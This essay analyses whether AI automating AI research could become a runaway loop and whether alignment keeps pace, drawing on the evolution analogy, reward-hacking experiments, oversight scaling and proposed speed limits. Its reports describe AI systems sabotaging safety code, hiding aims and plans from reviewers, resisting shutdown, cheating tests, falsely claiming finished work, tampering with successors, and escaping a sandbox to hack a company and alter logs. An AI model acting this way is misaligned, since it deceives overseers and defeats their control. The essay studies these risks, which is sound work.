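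METR's assessment came out six weeks after Naam's essay and included unreleased models that outsiders couldn't have included in their curves. It is good evidence that progress has accelerated at least somewhat, but it doesn't refute Naam's main argument, because a laboratory can double its pace without a runaway acceleration. If AI caused the doubling, each improvement in AI is contributing more research than Naam's estimate suggests, but that estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of at least five for the loop to sustain itself.

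Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic and thinks its case rests on many assumptions. He also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most ways even without an explosion.

### What AI researchers expected

A year before METR's assessment, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and covered whether AI would automate AI research, what that would look like, how companies would use such systems, and what risks and rules might follow.

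Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a gradual path from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with researchers at the leading companies taking explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Almost all supported more transparency, but they were divided over regulatory "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response if a developer crosses them.

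We can't generalize from these numbers to AI researchers as a whole. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and the team found many of the candidates through papers and workshops on self-improvement or through contacts in AI safety. People who worry about the subject were probably more likely to take part. The company researchers may have been better informed about the latest systems, but their employers benefit when people believe AI is about to become extremely powerful.

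The participants expected AI to speed up human researchers first, then handle parts of projects alone, and finally run complete research cycles. Based on METR's findings, Anthropic is mainly at the first stage. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although staff described "signs of life". Seventeen participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal use. If they do, outsiders will depend even more on assessments like METR's to learn how fast AI is improving.

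### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident than before that an intelligence explosion would follow. More capable AI has added more research labour than Davidson expected, and the extra labour has produced more progress than the strictest compute-bottleneck theories allow. But a bottleneck could appear later, or further gains might require larger training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

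If AI doubles the pace of AI research, the resulting feedback loop may or may not sustain itself. Suppose AI doubles the pace at two laboratories, so that a gain of 15 benchmark points takes six months instead of a year. Staff and compute then stay fixed, and each 15-point gain requires 1.7 times as much research as the one before. At laboratory A, each gain increases the amount of research done per month by 50%, so the next gain takes longer. At laboratory B, each gain doubles the amount of research done per month, so the next gain takes less time.

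| 15-point gain | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| First after the doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Third | 7.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Fourth | 8.7 months | 3.7 months |

Laboratory A is already slowing down while laboratory B keeps accelerating, but about a year after the doubling, when both have gained 30 points, B is less than two months ahead. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to detect this difference. Real laboratories also hire people and buy chips. If the new staff and chips added 20 per cent to A's research with each gain, A's progress would speed up too, even though its feedback loop could not sustain itself.

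To tell the two apart, a laboratory would have to measure how much extra research each improvement in AI produces and how much more research the next improvement needs. It could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, keep staff and compute equal, and compare how much each group improves training efficiency. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the gain per benchmark point is rising towards the threshold, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 15 per cent. The laboratory could use its records of algorithmic progress and research effort to help check that threshold.

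Even this might not end the argument. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same new data differently. Better measurements would still narrow the disagreement. Anthropic already has some, including the estimates of algorithmic progress that it redacted from METR's assessment.

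## Does evolution show that trained minds abandon their training goals?

The danger of faster AI research depends heavily on what goals the resulting systems have. The best-known argument that developers may not be able to choose those goals comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception. This shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that pursues another. It is weak evidence about how often AI training will do the same, because developers have options that evolution lacked. Experiments on AI models are now better evidence, and their results are mixed.

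### The analogy

Natural selection spreads genes that leave more copies in later generations. Biologists measure this as inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own offspring plus its effect on how many offspring its relatives have, weighted by how closely they are related to it.

1. For millions of years, selection favoured genes in our ancestors only for their effect on fitness.
2. The brains it produced didn't aim at fitness. They wanted things that usually led to it, such as sweet food, sex and status.
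3. In ancestral conditions, people who pursued these things tended to leave surviving children, so the difference hardly mattered.
4. People later learned to change their conditions. They made contraceptives, and sweeteners such as sucralose, which is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and provides almost no energy.
5. So an optimiser, meaning a process that keeps selecting for one thing, can produce a mind whose aims match that thing only in the original conditions.
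6. AI training is an optimiser too, so a trained AI may behave well only in conditions like those of its training.

Few people dispute the fifth step as a bare possibility. The argument is about how much it tells us about AI.

Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains how the mismatch arose. Animals could not foresee that fat eaten in autumn would help them survive the winter and breed in spring, but they could learn that fatty food tastes good. When some animals evolved brains capable of planning, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. That was a much smaller change than rebuilding motivation around fitness, a concept nobody had before the twentieth century. Yudkowsky mostly blamed evolution's stupidity and wrote that a human engineer would have stated the goal explicitly.

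That explanation would be a reason not to expect the same failure in AI if developers could state the goal explicitly. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argued that they can't. They can score a network's outward behaviour, but have no general way to put a chosen aim inside it or check that it is there. He also wrote that farming didn't separate human behaviour from fitness, but that a late burst of technology broke many of the old connections between them at once. The change was less sudden than this implies, since people have used forms of condom for at least 5,000 years and infanticide is even older.

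Yudkowsky and Soares made the analogy central to the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book emphasises how hard the outcome is to predict. As Hanson (2025) paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, someone who knew only that selection had shaped humans could hardly have guessed that they would like ice cream, or sex with contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of Oreos and Doritos. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat well, but when technology improved, a small difference between what they pursued and what was good for them became a large one.

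### The sharp left turn

Soares had already made the argument more specific in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some AI will eventually begin to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". It doesn't require the AI to redesign itself, since humans surpassed other animals without redesigning their own brains.

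Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues goals described in English, lets certain characters switch it off, and answers moral questions correctly. Then its abilities extend far beyond its training. It still judges evidence well, because OpenMind's training against wishful thinking carries over, but it is no longer willing to be switched off, because then it couldn't achieve whatever it is pursuing.

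Soares argues that this difference arises because many kinds of task teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons have a simple common structure, much as the rules of arithmetic apply to both apples and money. In his view, training therefore pulls a system towards methods that also work elsewhere. These methods serve almost any goal, and no similar force pulls the system's goal towards the one its developers intended. *AGI Ruin* adds that a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which training then corrects. But if a system's goal differs from the intended one only in situations that never come up in training, training has no error to correct.

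Greater ability might also undo alignment that seemed to work. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown with training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. It may learn the exception for the cases it has practised, but its general method still gives 444.

The part about abilities is persuasive. As Steven Byrnes notes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the scientific method worked in seventeenth-century physics and works in biotechnology now. Experiments can also show whether a belief is true, but not whether a goal is good. The timing is less certain. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that matter and energy are equivalent, yet the industrial revolution gave people huge amounts of energy without enabling them to create matter. Similarly, even if scientific skill and the determined pursuit of goals have a common structure, AI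 could become a superhuman scientist long before it pursued any goal firmly enough to resist shutdown.

Other researchers argue that alignment should generalise further than ability, because it is easier to know what people want than to know how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one. An AI that learned such preferences could apply them to plans nobody yet knows how to carry out. Byrnes thinks this works only if the AI is robustly motivated by what it has learned. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar distinction by noting that one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Still, a language model has learned much about human wishes before alignment training starts, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness, so selection could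 not have given them a desire for it. That makes the developers' task easier than evolution's, though it doesn't guarantee success.

Soares says that correct answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects a more capable system to give such answers regardless of its goals. He admits that people who doubt his thesis may keep doubting it until it is too late, since most of the warning evidence he expects is already available. This makes the thesis hard to test, although he says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

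### Genomes and networks

Pope objects that natural selection and AI training act on different things. Selection changes genes, which build a brain's reward system and its way of learning. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts the network's own parameters after each batch of examples to reduce its errors.

Pope argues that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs, because each person's brain learns afresh from the world around it. A child likes ice cream because they have tasted it and found it rewarding, not because a habit learned on the savannah has misfired in a new setting. The example therefore doesn't show how a finished AI would behave after its release.

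| In humans | If selection is the training | If a lifetime is the training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' design work |
| Genome | Trained parameters | Training code and reward function |
| Learning during life | What the model does after release | Gradient descent |

Pope prefers the comparison in the right-hand column. It also provides billions of examples instead of one, because every upbringing is a case of a mind learning its values. Byrnes agrees that this comparison is better, but thinks a version of the warning still holds. He imagines Ev, a demigod who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago and wanted people to have high fitness. Ev gave them sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food, tested them in Africa and adjusted the design until they reproduced well. When Ev returns in 2025, she finds them taking drugs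 to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring video games instead of the countryside.

Ev's people created most of these surprises by inventing things that were not in the test environment. Byrnes expects the same of any AI that can generate ideas, reject the bad ones and build on the rest, because it will keep discovering options its developers never considered. He accepts that developers might foresee more than Ev did, but he still expects surprises.

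If Pope is right that people like ice cream because their brains reward them for eating it, developers face a different danger, that of rewarding the wrong behaviour. They often do this by accident, for instance when a programming test gives full marks to code that only appears to work.

*AGI Ruin* addresses the objection that gradient descent passes on more information than natural selection does. It answers that evolution is the only observed case of an optimiser producing general intelligence. But a single case may not be typical, and the lack of other cases doesn't make the differences between evolution and gradient descent unimportant.

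### Eight billion copies

In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Cannell argues that humans, the analogy's example of failure, are really a success. He measures evolutionary success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and estimates that humans have more than 10,000 times as many as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligent minds usually abandoned reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out this way, but we have found none.

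The commenter TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Suppose a gene always gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but its spread gradually halves everyone's number of offspring. The gene still spreads to the whole species. If the population was stable before, each generation is then only 55 per cent the size of the last (1.1 × 0.5), and the species dies out. A large population therefore doesn't show that its members are pursuing what selection favoured.

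The two continued the discussion in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre pointed out that hardly any men are keen to donate sperm, although it would be an easy way to have many more children. Cannell answered that many individuals fail to reproduce in most species, and that the total across the species is what matters. He thought a brain running on 20 watts could not calculate how every action affects fitness, so a set of simpler desires was the best available design.

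*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), also by Soares, asks what people would choose if they could have anything. Most parents would still love their children if the children somehow replaced their DNA with silicon, and few people would agree to die and be replaced by something that spread their genes more efficiently. People do value children, and what they value has so far overlapped heavily with fitness. Soares expects this overlap to shrink as technology offers more extreme options. Cannell rejects this argument as circular because it uses a forecast of failure to prove that failure has already occurred.

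Cannell is right that the record so far contains no catastrophe. But population growth is a poor test of what people want, since farming and medicine would have increased our numbers whatever our reasons for inventing them. Cannell also limits his reassurance, because his argument relies on a large population in which individual failures average out. He compares a sudden takeover by one AI to one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and gives only a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the result would still be reasonably good for human fitness.

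### Did evolution have a goal?

Some critics think the analogy fails at an earlier step, because nothing ever trained our ancestors to pursue fitness. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, whatever the trait is. Dark peppered moths became common when soot blackened English towns, because birds overlooked them, and pale moths returned when the air cleared. Both changes count as "higher fitness", even though selection favoured opposite colours. Humans likewise inherited many desires, including the desire to have children and look after them, and they still act on those desires. Developers can train an AI towards one target throughout, so they might expect it to be more faithful to that target than humans are to fitness.

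Both colours, however, spread because they kept moths alive, so survival and reproduction are a better summary of what selection favoured than any list of colours. Similarly, a program learning the board game Go changes its tactics as its opponents improve, but its objective is still to win.

TekhneMakre eventually accepted that evolution has no goals, since it makes no plans, and proposed calling humans "selection-misaligned" instead. The term covers any case in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. Soares isn't comforted by evolution's lack of a particular goal, because human wishes are inconsistent too, and a powerful AI might regard them as we regard evolution's supposed goals.

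With this rewording, the analogy still gives developers reason to worry that selecting for good behaviour won't produce good aims. But if evolution had no goal, we can't say that humans departed from it catastrophically, so we can't use the human case to predict that AI will depart catastrophically from its training goals.

### Testing and breeding

AI developers can, at least in part, examine a model, test it in imagined situations and correct it before releasing it, none of which evolution could do with brains. Christiano therefore considers animal breeding a better analogy. If careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, he would expect those traits to hold across the present range of human behaviour, and perhaps to fail only far beyond it. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* likewise argues that training a model for a particular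 task is more like selective breeding than natural selection.

Breeders can select only for traits they check, though. Breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems. A MIRI employee made the same point with tigers. A tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for being hard for prey to see produced an animal that is bright orange to human eyes. An AI could similarly pass every test but differ from what its developers wanted in some way no test covered.

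One answer is that networks tend to learn simple solutions that fit their training data, so their behavior in untested situations isn't arbitrary. This helps only if the simplest solution is the intended one. A rule such as "do what earns a high score" may be simpler than "do what the developers meant", and both fit the data wherever the scoring is correct.

Byrnes separates testing before release from supervision afterwards. He doubts that testing can give high confidence in a system that keeps learning, just as knowing a person at twenty doesn't tell you what they will value at fifty. He thinks supervision is a more important difference from evolution, because Ev was absent for 100,000 years. How well supervision works depends partly on whether people can keep up with what the AI is doing.

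Pope offers some evidence that alignment methods keep working as AI technology changes. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in AI, which make 88 pairs, and doubts that any pair would conflict catastrophically. Training with human feedback, for example, should still work after developers change how they balance parameters and data. This is reassuring about ordinary progress, but none of the eleven advances produced a jump in ability like the one Soares predicts.

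### Experiments on trained aims

A trained agent's skills can carry over to a new situation even when the intended goal does not. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in a simple video game to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran to the end of the level and often missed the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, so in this case the developers could fix the problem once they knew which two goals they had confused.

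Anthropic studied a more worrying case in large language models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues examined reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with a signal that the test software treats as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where these cheats worked.

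The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it became worse on all the researchers' measures of misalignment, although they had not trained it for any of the other behaviours measured. When they asked it to work on code for research into reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. It also reasoned about hiding its real aims in half of its answers to a simple question about its goals.

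Standard training with human feedback on chat-like prompts corrected the model's behaviour in chat, but the model remained misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time. Apparently the cheating spread to other behaviour largely because the model had learned to associate cheating with being bad.

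The researchers had taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it, so these figures don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. They do show that an error in the reward can affect much more than the behaviour it rewards. In that respect the result is worse than the evolutionary example, since a taste for sweeteners doesn't make people dishonest. But a sentence of explanation removed most of the harm, a remedy that wasn't available in human evolution.

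Good behaviour can also carry over to situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on that test to about zero, even though the test put the model itself in the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but the model did no better on separate audits.

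Natural selection resembles the least successful of these methods. It could reward behaviour in the situations that came up, but it could not teach the reasons for that behaviour. The results therefore support the analogy as a warning about training on examples alone, but they also suggest that developers have better methods. However, a near-zero score on a fictional dilemma doesn't show that the model would behave well with real power.

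Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gives no success rate, but his team studies the models' internals, and his judgement fits the example of the model that behaved well in chat and badly as an agent. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some training generalises widely, but Lindsey's statement suggests that developers can't yet rely on getting that result.

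### What the analogy still adds

These experiments have largely replaced the evolution analogy for today's models, because they involve actual AI training and researchers can change one part of it at a time to find out what caused a failure. The philosopher William MacAskill accepts evolution as a way to explain to a layperson that training may not produce the intended behaviour in new conditions, but calls it a bad guide to how hard alignment is. The experiments support both points, since the outcome varied enormously with the method.

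Evolution still offers an example of a mind gaining the ability to remake its surroundings, which no laboratory has tested. Soares's thesis is about what happens when ability rises, but the experiments mostly changed the situation while the model's ability stayed about the same. Our ancestors' desires fitted their conditions for hundreds of thousands of years before new options revealed a mismatch, so a long record of good behaviour can hide a similar mismatch.

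Researchers could test part of the thesis by giving the same alignment training to a series of increasingly capable models. If Soares is right, the gap between their behaviour in familiar and unfamiliar situations should widen as ability rises. His argument would be weaker if the gap did not widen. However, no safe experiment can give a model a real opportunity to take control.

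## Does faster progress make alignment harder?

Faster progress would probably make alignment harder, though nobody knows by how much. Developers find many faults by testing a model, and they need time to fix them before a stronger one arrives. If tests on today's models reveal little about much stronger ones, extra time for testing would help less than it seems. AI may also speed up safety research enough to make up for much of the lost time.

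### Less time and larger jumps

If AI progresses at today's pace for three years and a company releases a new model every three months, the company can check twelve models, each three months' progress ahead of the last. If the same progress takes one year, as it did in about 60 per cent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the company can check only four models, each three times as far ahead of the last. It could keep the steps between models small by releasing one every month, but it would have a third of the time to check each one.

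| Schedule | Number of checks | Progress between models, at today's pace | Time for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, a model every three months | 12 | 3 months | 3 months |
| One year, a model every three months | 4 | 9 months | 3 months |
| One year, a model every month | 12 | 3 months | 1 month |

Large jumps in capability are risky because a fault can be harmless in one model and serious in a much stronger one. With small jumps, developers have a better chance of seeing the fault grow and correcting it. Short intervals between models add to the risk because faults take time to understand. If researchers need four months to trace a fault, the newest model will be four months of progress ahead of the one they studied. If progress were three times as fast, the gap would equal a year of progress at the original rate, and their fix might no longer work.

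AI can shorten some of this work, but some of it needs calendar time. GovAI gives an example from biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another. Alignment research has slow steps too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some faults may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

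### Weaker oversight

Speed also gives companies a reason to take people out of the process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is happening. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, and cites a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time idle, waiting for a person. Without the waiting, such a session would finish five times as fast. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research work, up from under 1 per cent in February, although people still set the broad direction and made the most important decisions.

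People now review a correspondingly small share of AI work. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review no more than about one in a million of all transcripts. AI models check the rest, but a monitor that shares a model's blind spots could miss the same faults.

Oversight also becomes less reliable when the overseer is much weaker than the system it oversees. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between the two and fits curves relating success in the game to general ability. It also considers a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger chess player would expect to take about 91 per cent of the points, Engels estimates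 that such a chain succeeds 52 per cent of the time in a debating game and 9 to 14 per cent of the time in three other games.

These results come from games, so they are weak evidence about the actual odds in a laboratory, but they show why smaller steps might not be enough. If a company could cross a gap in one step with a 50 per cent chance of success, three smaller steps would each need a 79 per cent chance to match it. Slower progress improves the odds only if the smaller steps are safe enough to make up for there being more of them.

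### Models that shape their successors

A misaligned model that does AI research could also pass its misalignment on to its successor. It could tamper with training data, or with the model that scores answers during training, and then weaken the tests that would reveal the damage. The successor would be misaligned and more capable, and could do the same to the next model. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

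Faster progress would let the cycle run further before anyone noticed. If a thorough audit takes six months and a company releases a model every three months, the audited model is two generations old when the results arrive. With monthly releases, it is six generations old. The cycle is still hypothetical, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Pistillo and colleagues think it could begin with the amount of research that companies already delegate to AI.

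### The first system that could escape

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment would be extremely hard even if progress were slow. Their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Developers can learn from a failure only if they are still able to correct the system afterwards.
2. So all the systems they learn from are ones that people could still control.
3. The first system able to escape correction will be more capable than those, and will have options that they lacked.
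4. Methods that worked on the earlier systems may therefore fail on this one, and developers won't get a second attempt.

On this view, twelve checks are only a little better than four, because all twelve come before the system that matters. Extra years would help mainly if researchers used them to develop a theory that could predict how an untested system would behave.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third concerns both a model's ability and its opportunity to escape, and slower progress helps only with ability. It can make the last controllable model almost as capable as the first uncontrollable one, but only the uncontrollable one has a real chance to escape. A model that behaves well because it expects people to catch any misbehavior has the same record as one that behaves well for better reasons.

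Developers can stage false opportunities, but models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. This supports Yudkowsky's worry about relying on tests, though better tests might distinguish the two kinds of model.

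Escape may also be a matter of degree. GovAI describes an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents hacking tests that they were meant to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. People regained control and studied what had happened. If dangerous systems usually fail in small ways first, developers will have warnings to learn from. Yudkowsky could answer that any failure people survive comes, by definition, from a system they could still correct. The incident is therefore weak evidence against his argument, but it shows that developers can see some escape attempts before AI is capable enough to escape permanently.

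### Alignment research done by AI

The opposite view is that alignment could be manageable even if progress is fast, because AI would speed up alignment research too. This requires alignment research to gain about as much from AI labour as capability research does. Suppose capabilities advance three times as fast as before. If alignment research also goes three times as fast, each step in capability comes with as much alignment work as it does now, but if it goes only 1.5 times as fast, each step comes with half as much.

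Equal gains in safety and capability research would only preserve today's ratio of safety to capability work, which may already be too low. Safety research would have to gain more than capability research just to keep up if stronger models are harder to align.

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI can do some of this research. They chose ten known faults in AI models, including deception, agreeing with a user who is wrong, and complying with prompts designed to bypass safeguards. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model's scores on three to five public tests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the result to choose its next method, continuing for up to 48 hours. The researchers barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model and rejected methods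 that clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on a method. Their methods covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human method on each of the seven after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

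Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so included some luck. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that they didn't need much guidance on problems of this kind.

In a second experiment, a weaker model had to align a slightly stronger one, which is closer to what a fast feedback loop would require. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had chosen the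 data to raise the model's score on that audit, so the result probably overstates how well aligned the model was. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A monitor caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. An agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have made the research look more successful than it was.

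### Research without a reliable score

All ten faults had public tests, so the agents could see whether they were making progress. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important alignment problems lack this advantage. Capability researchers can train a model, measure its performance and try again. But alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would cause harm by giving it the chance to, so they have to use indirect tests and judge what the results imply.

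People often make this kind of judgement badly. If developers train AI researchers to produce work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers can't see. These AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For instance, one could name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers could become confident in a dangerous system even if none of their AI researchers was trying to deceive them.

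Combining results is also difficult because they may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing all three. If all three fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, the chance is still 10 per cent. Copies of one AI model share their training and many of their blind spots, so a thousand studies by those copies could provide much less evidence than a thousand studies by different people.

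Current models already make the kind of errors that would cause trouble. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task 29 per cent of the time. People can catch such behaviour fairly easily when a model is writing a program, but it would be much harder to catch if the model were judging whether the next model is safe.

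Safety research may therefore fall behind on faults that developers can't measure, even if it keeps pace on the rest. Chen and colleagues also expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A company could partly compensate by giving safety a larger share of its AI labour. If capability research gains twice as much from each hour of that labour, safety research would need twice the hours to keep up. But extra hours won't help with questions whose answers neither people nor AI can judge reliably. Competition also discourages companies from moving labour to safety, so GovAI suggests that governments could support safety research with tax incentives, prizes or a share of computing power.

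### Do more capable models behave worse?

The evidence shows no simple trend in misalignment as models become more capable. If misalignment shrank with capability, faster progress would be less of a concern.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently, as if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They divided a model's error into two parts:

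error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias and a variance of 16. Both models have a total squared error of 16. "Incoherence" is the share of that error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

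The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones on easy questions but no more consistent on the hardest questions, and sometimes less so, although that trend was noisy.

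Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the misalignment cycle is less likely, since secretly passing an aim through several generations of models would take sustained effort. Repeated testing would also reveal many of the faults. Developers can reduce random errors by averaging several answers, but not when a single action does irreversible damage.

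But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model's bias and variance both fall. If total error falls from 20 to 5 while incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4. The study also used tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, consistent errors could dominate as the model gets better at pursuing it. Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking suggest that faulty objectives are a real risk.

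A recent case shows that a stronger model can behave worse than the one before it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not quite met its safety standard, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive people and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says it was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially at working without human help.

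One model doesn't establish a trend, and OpenAI's tests did catch the problem. But the company had planned to release the model the following month, so a fault like this can appear with only weeks left to deal with it. A company that cancels a release can also still use the model in its own research, where it could affect later models. Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

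### Waiting before the next round

Some proposals would slow the feedback loop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement.

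The limit would be a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would lengthen the loop's generation time. It could also help safety research keep pace, because the restriction covers only capabilities work. If a company replaced its best model every six months, safety researchers could use each new model for up to three months before capabilities researchers could.

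Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports the idea but thinks the wait is too short. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI progress predicts that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. The delay is small partly because a company could continue its research with older models during the wait.

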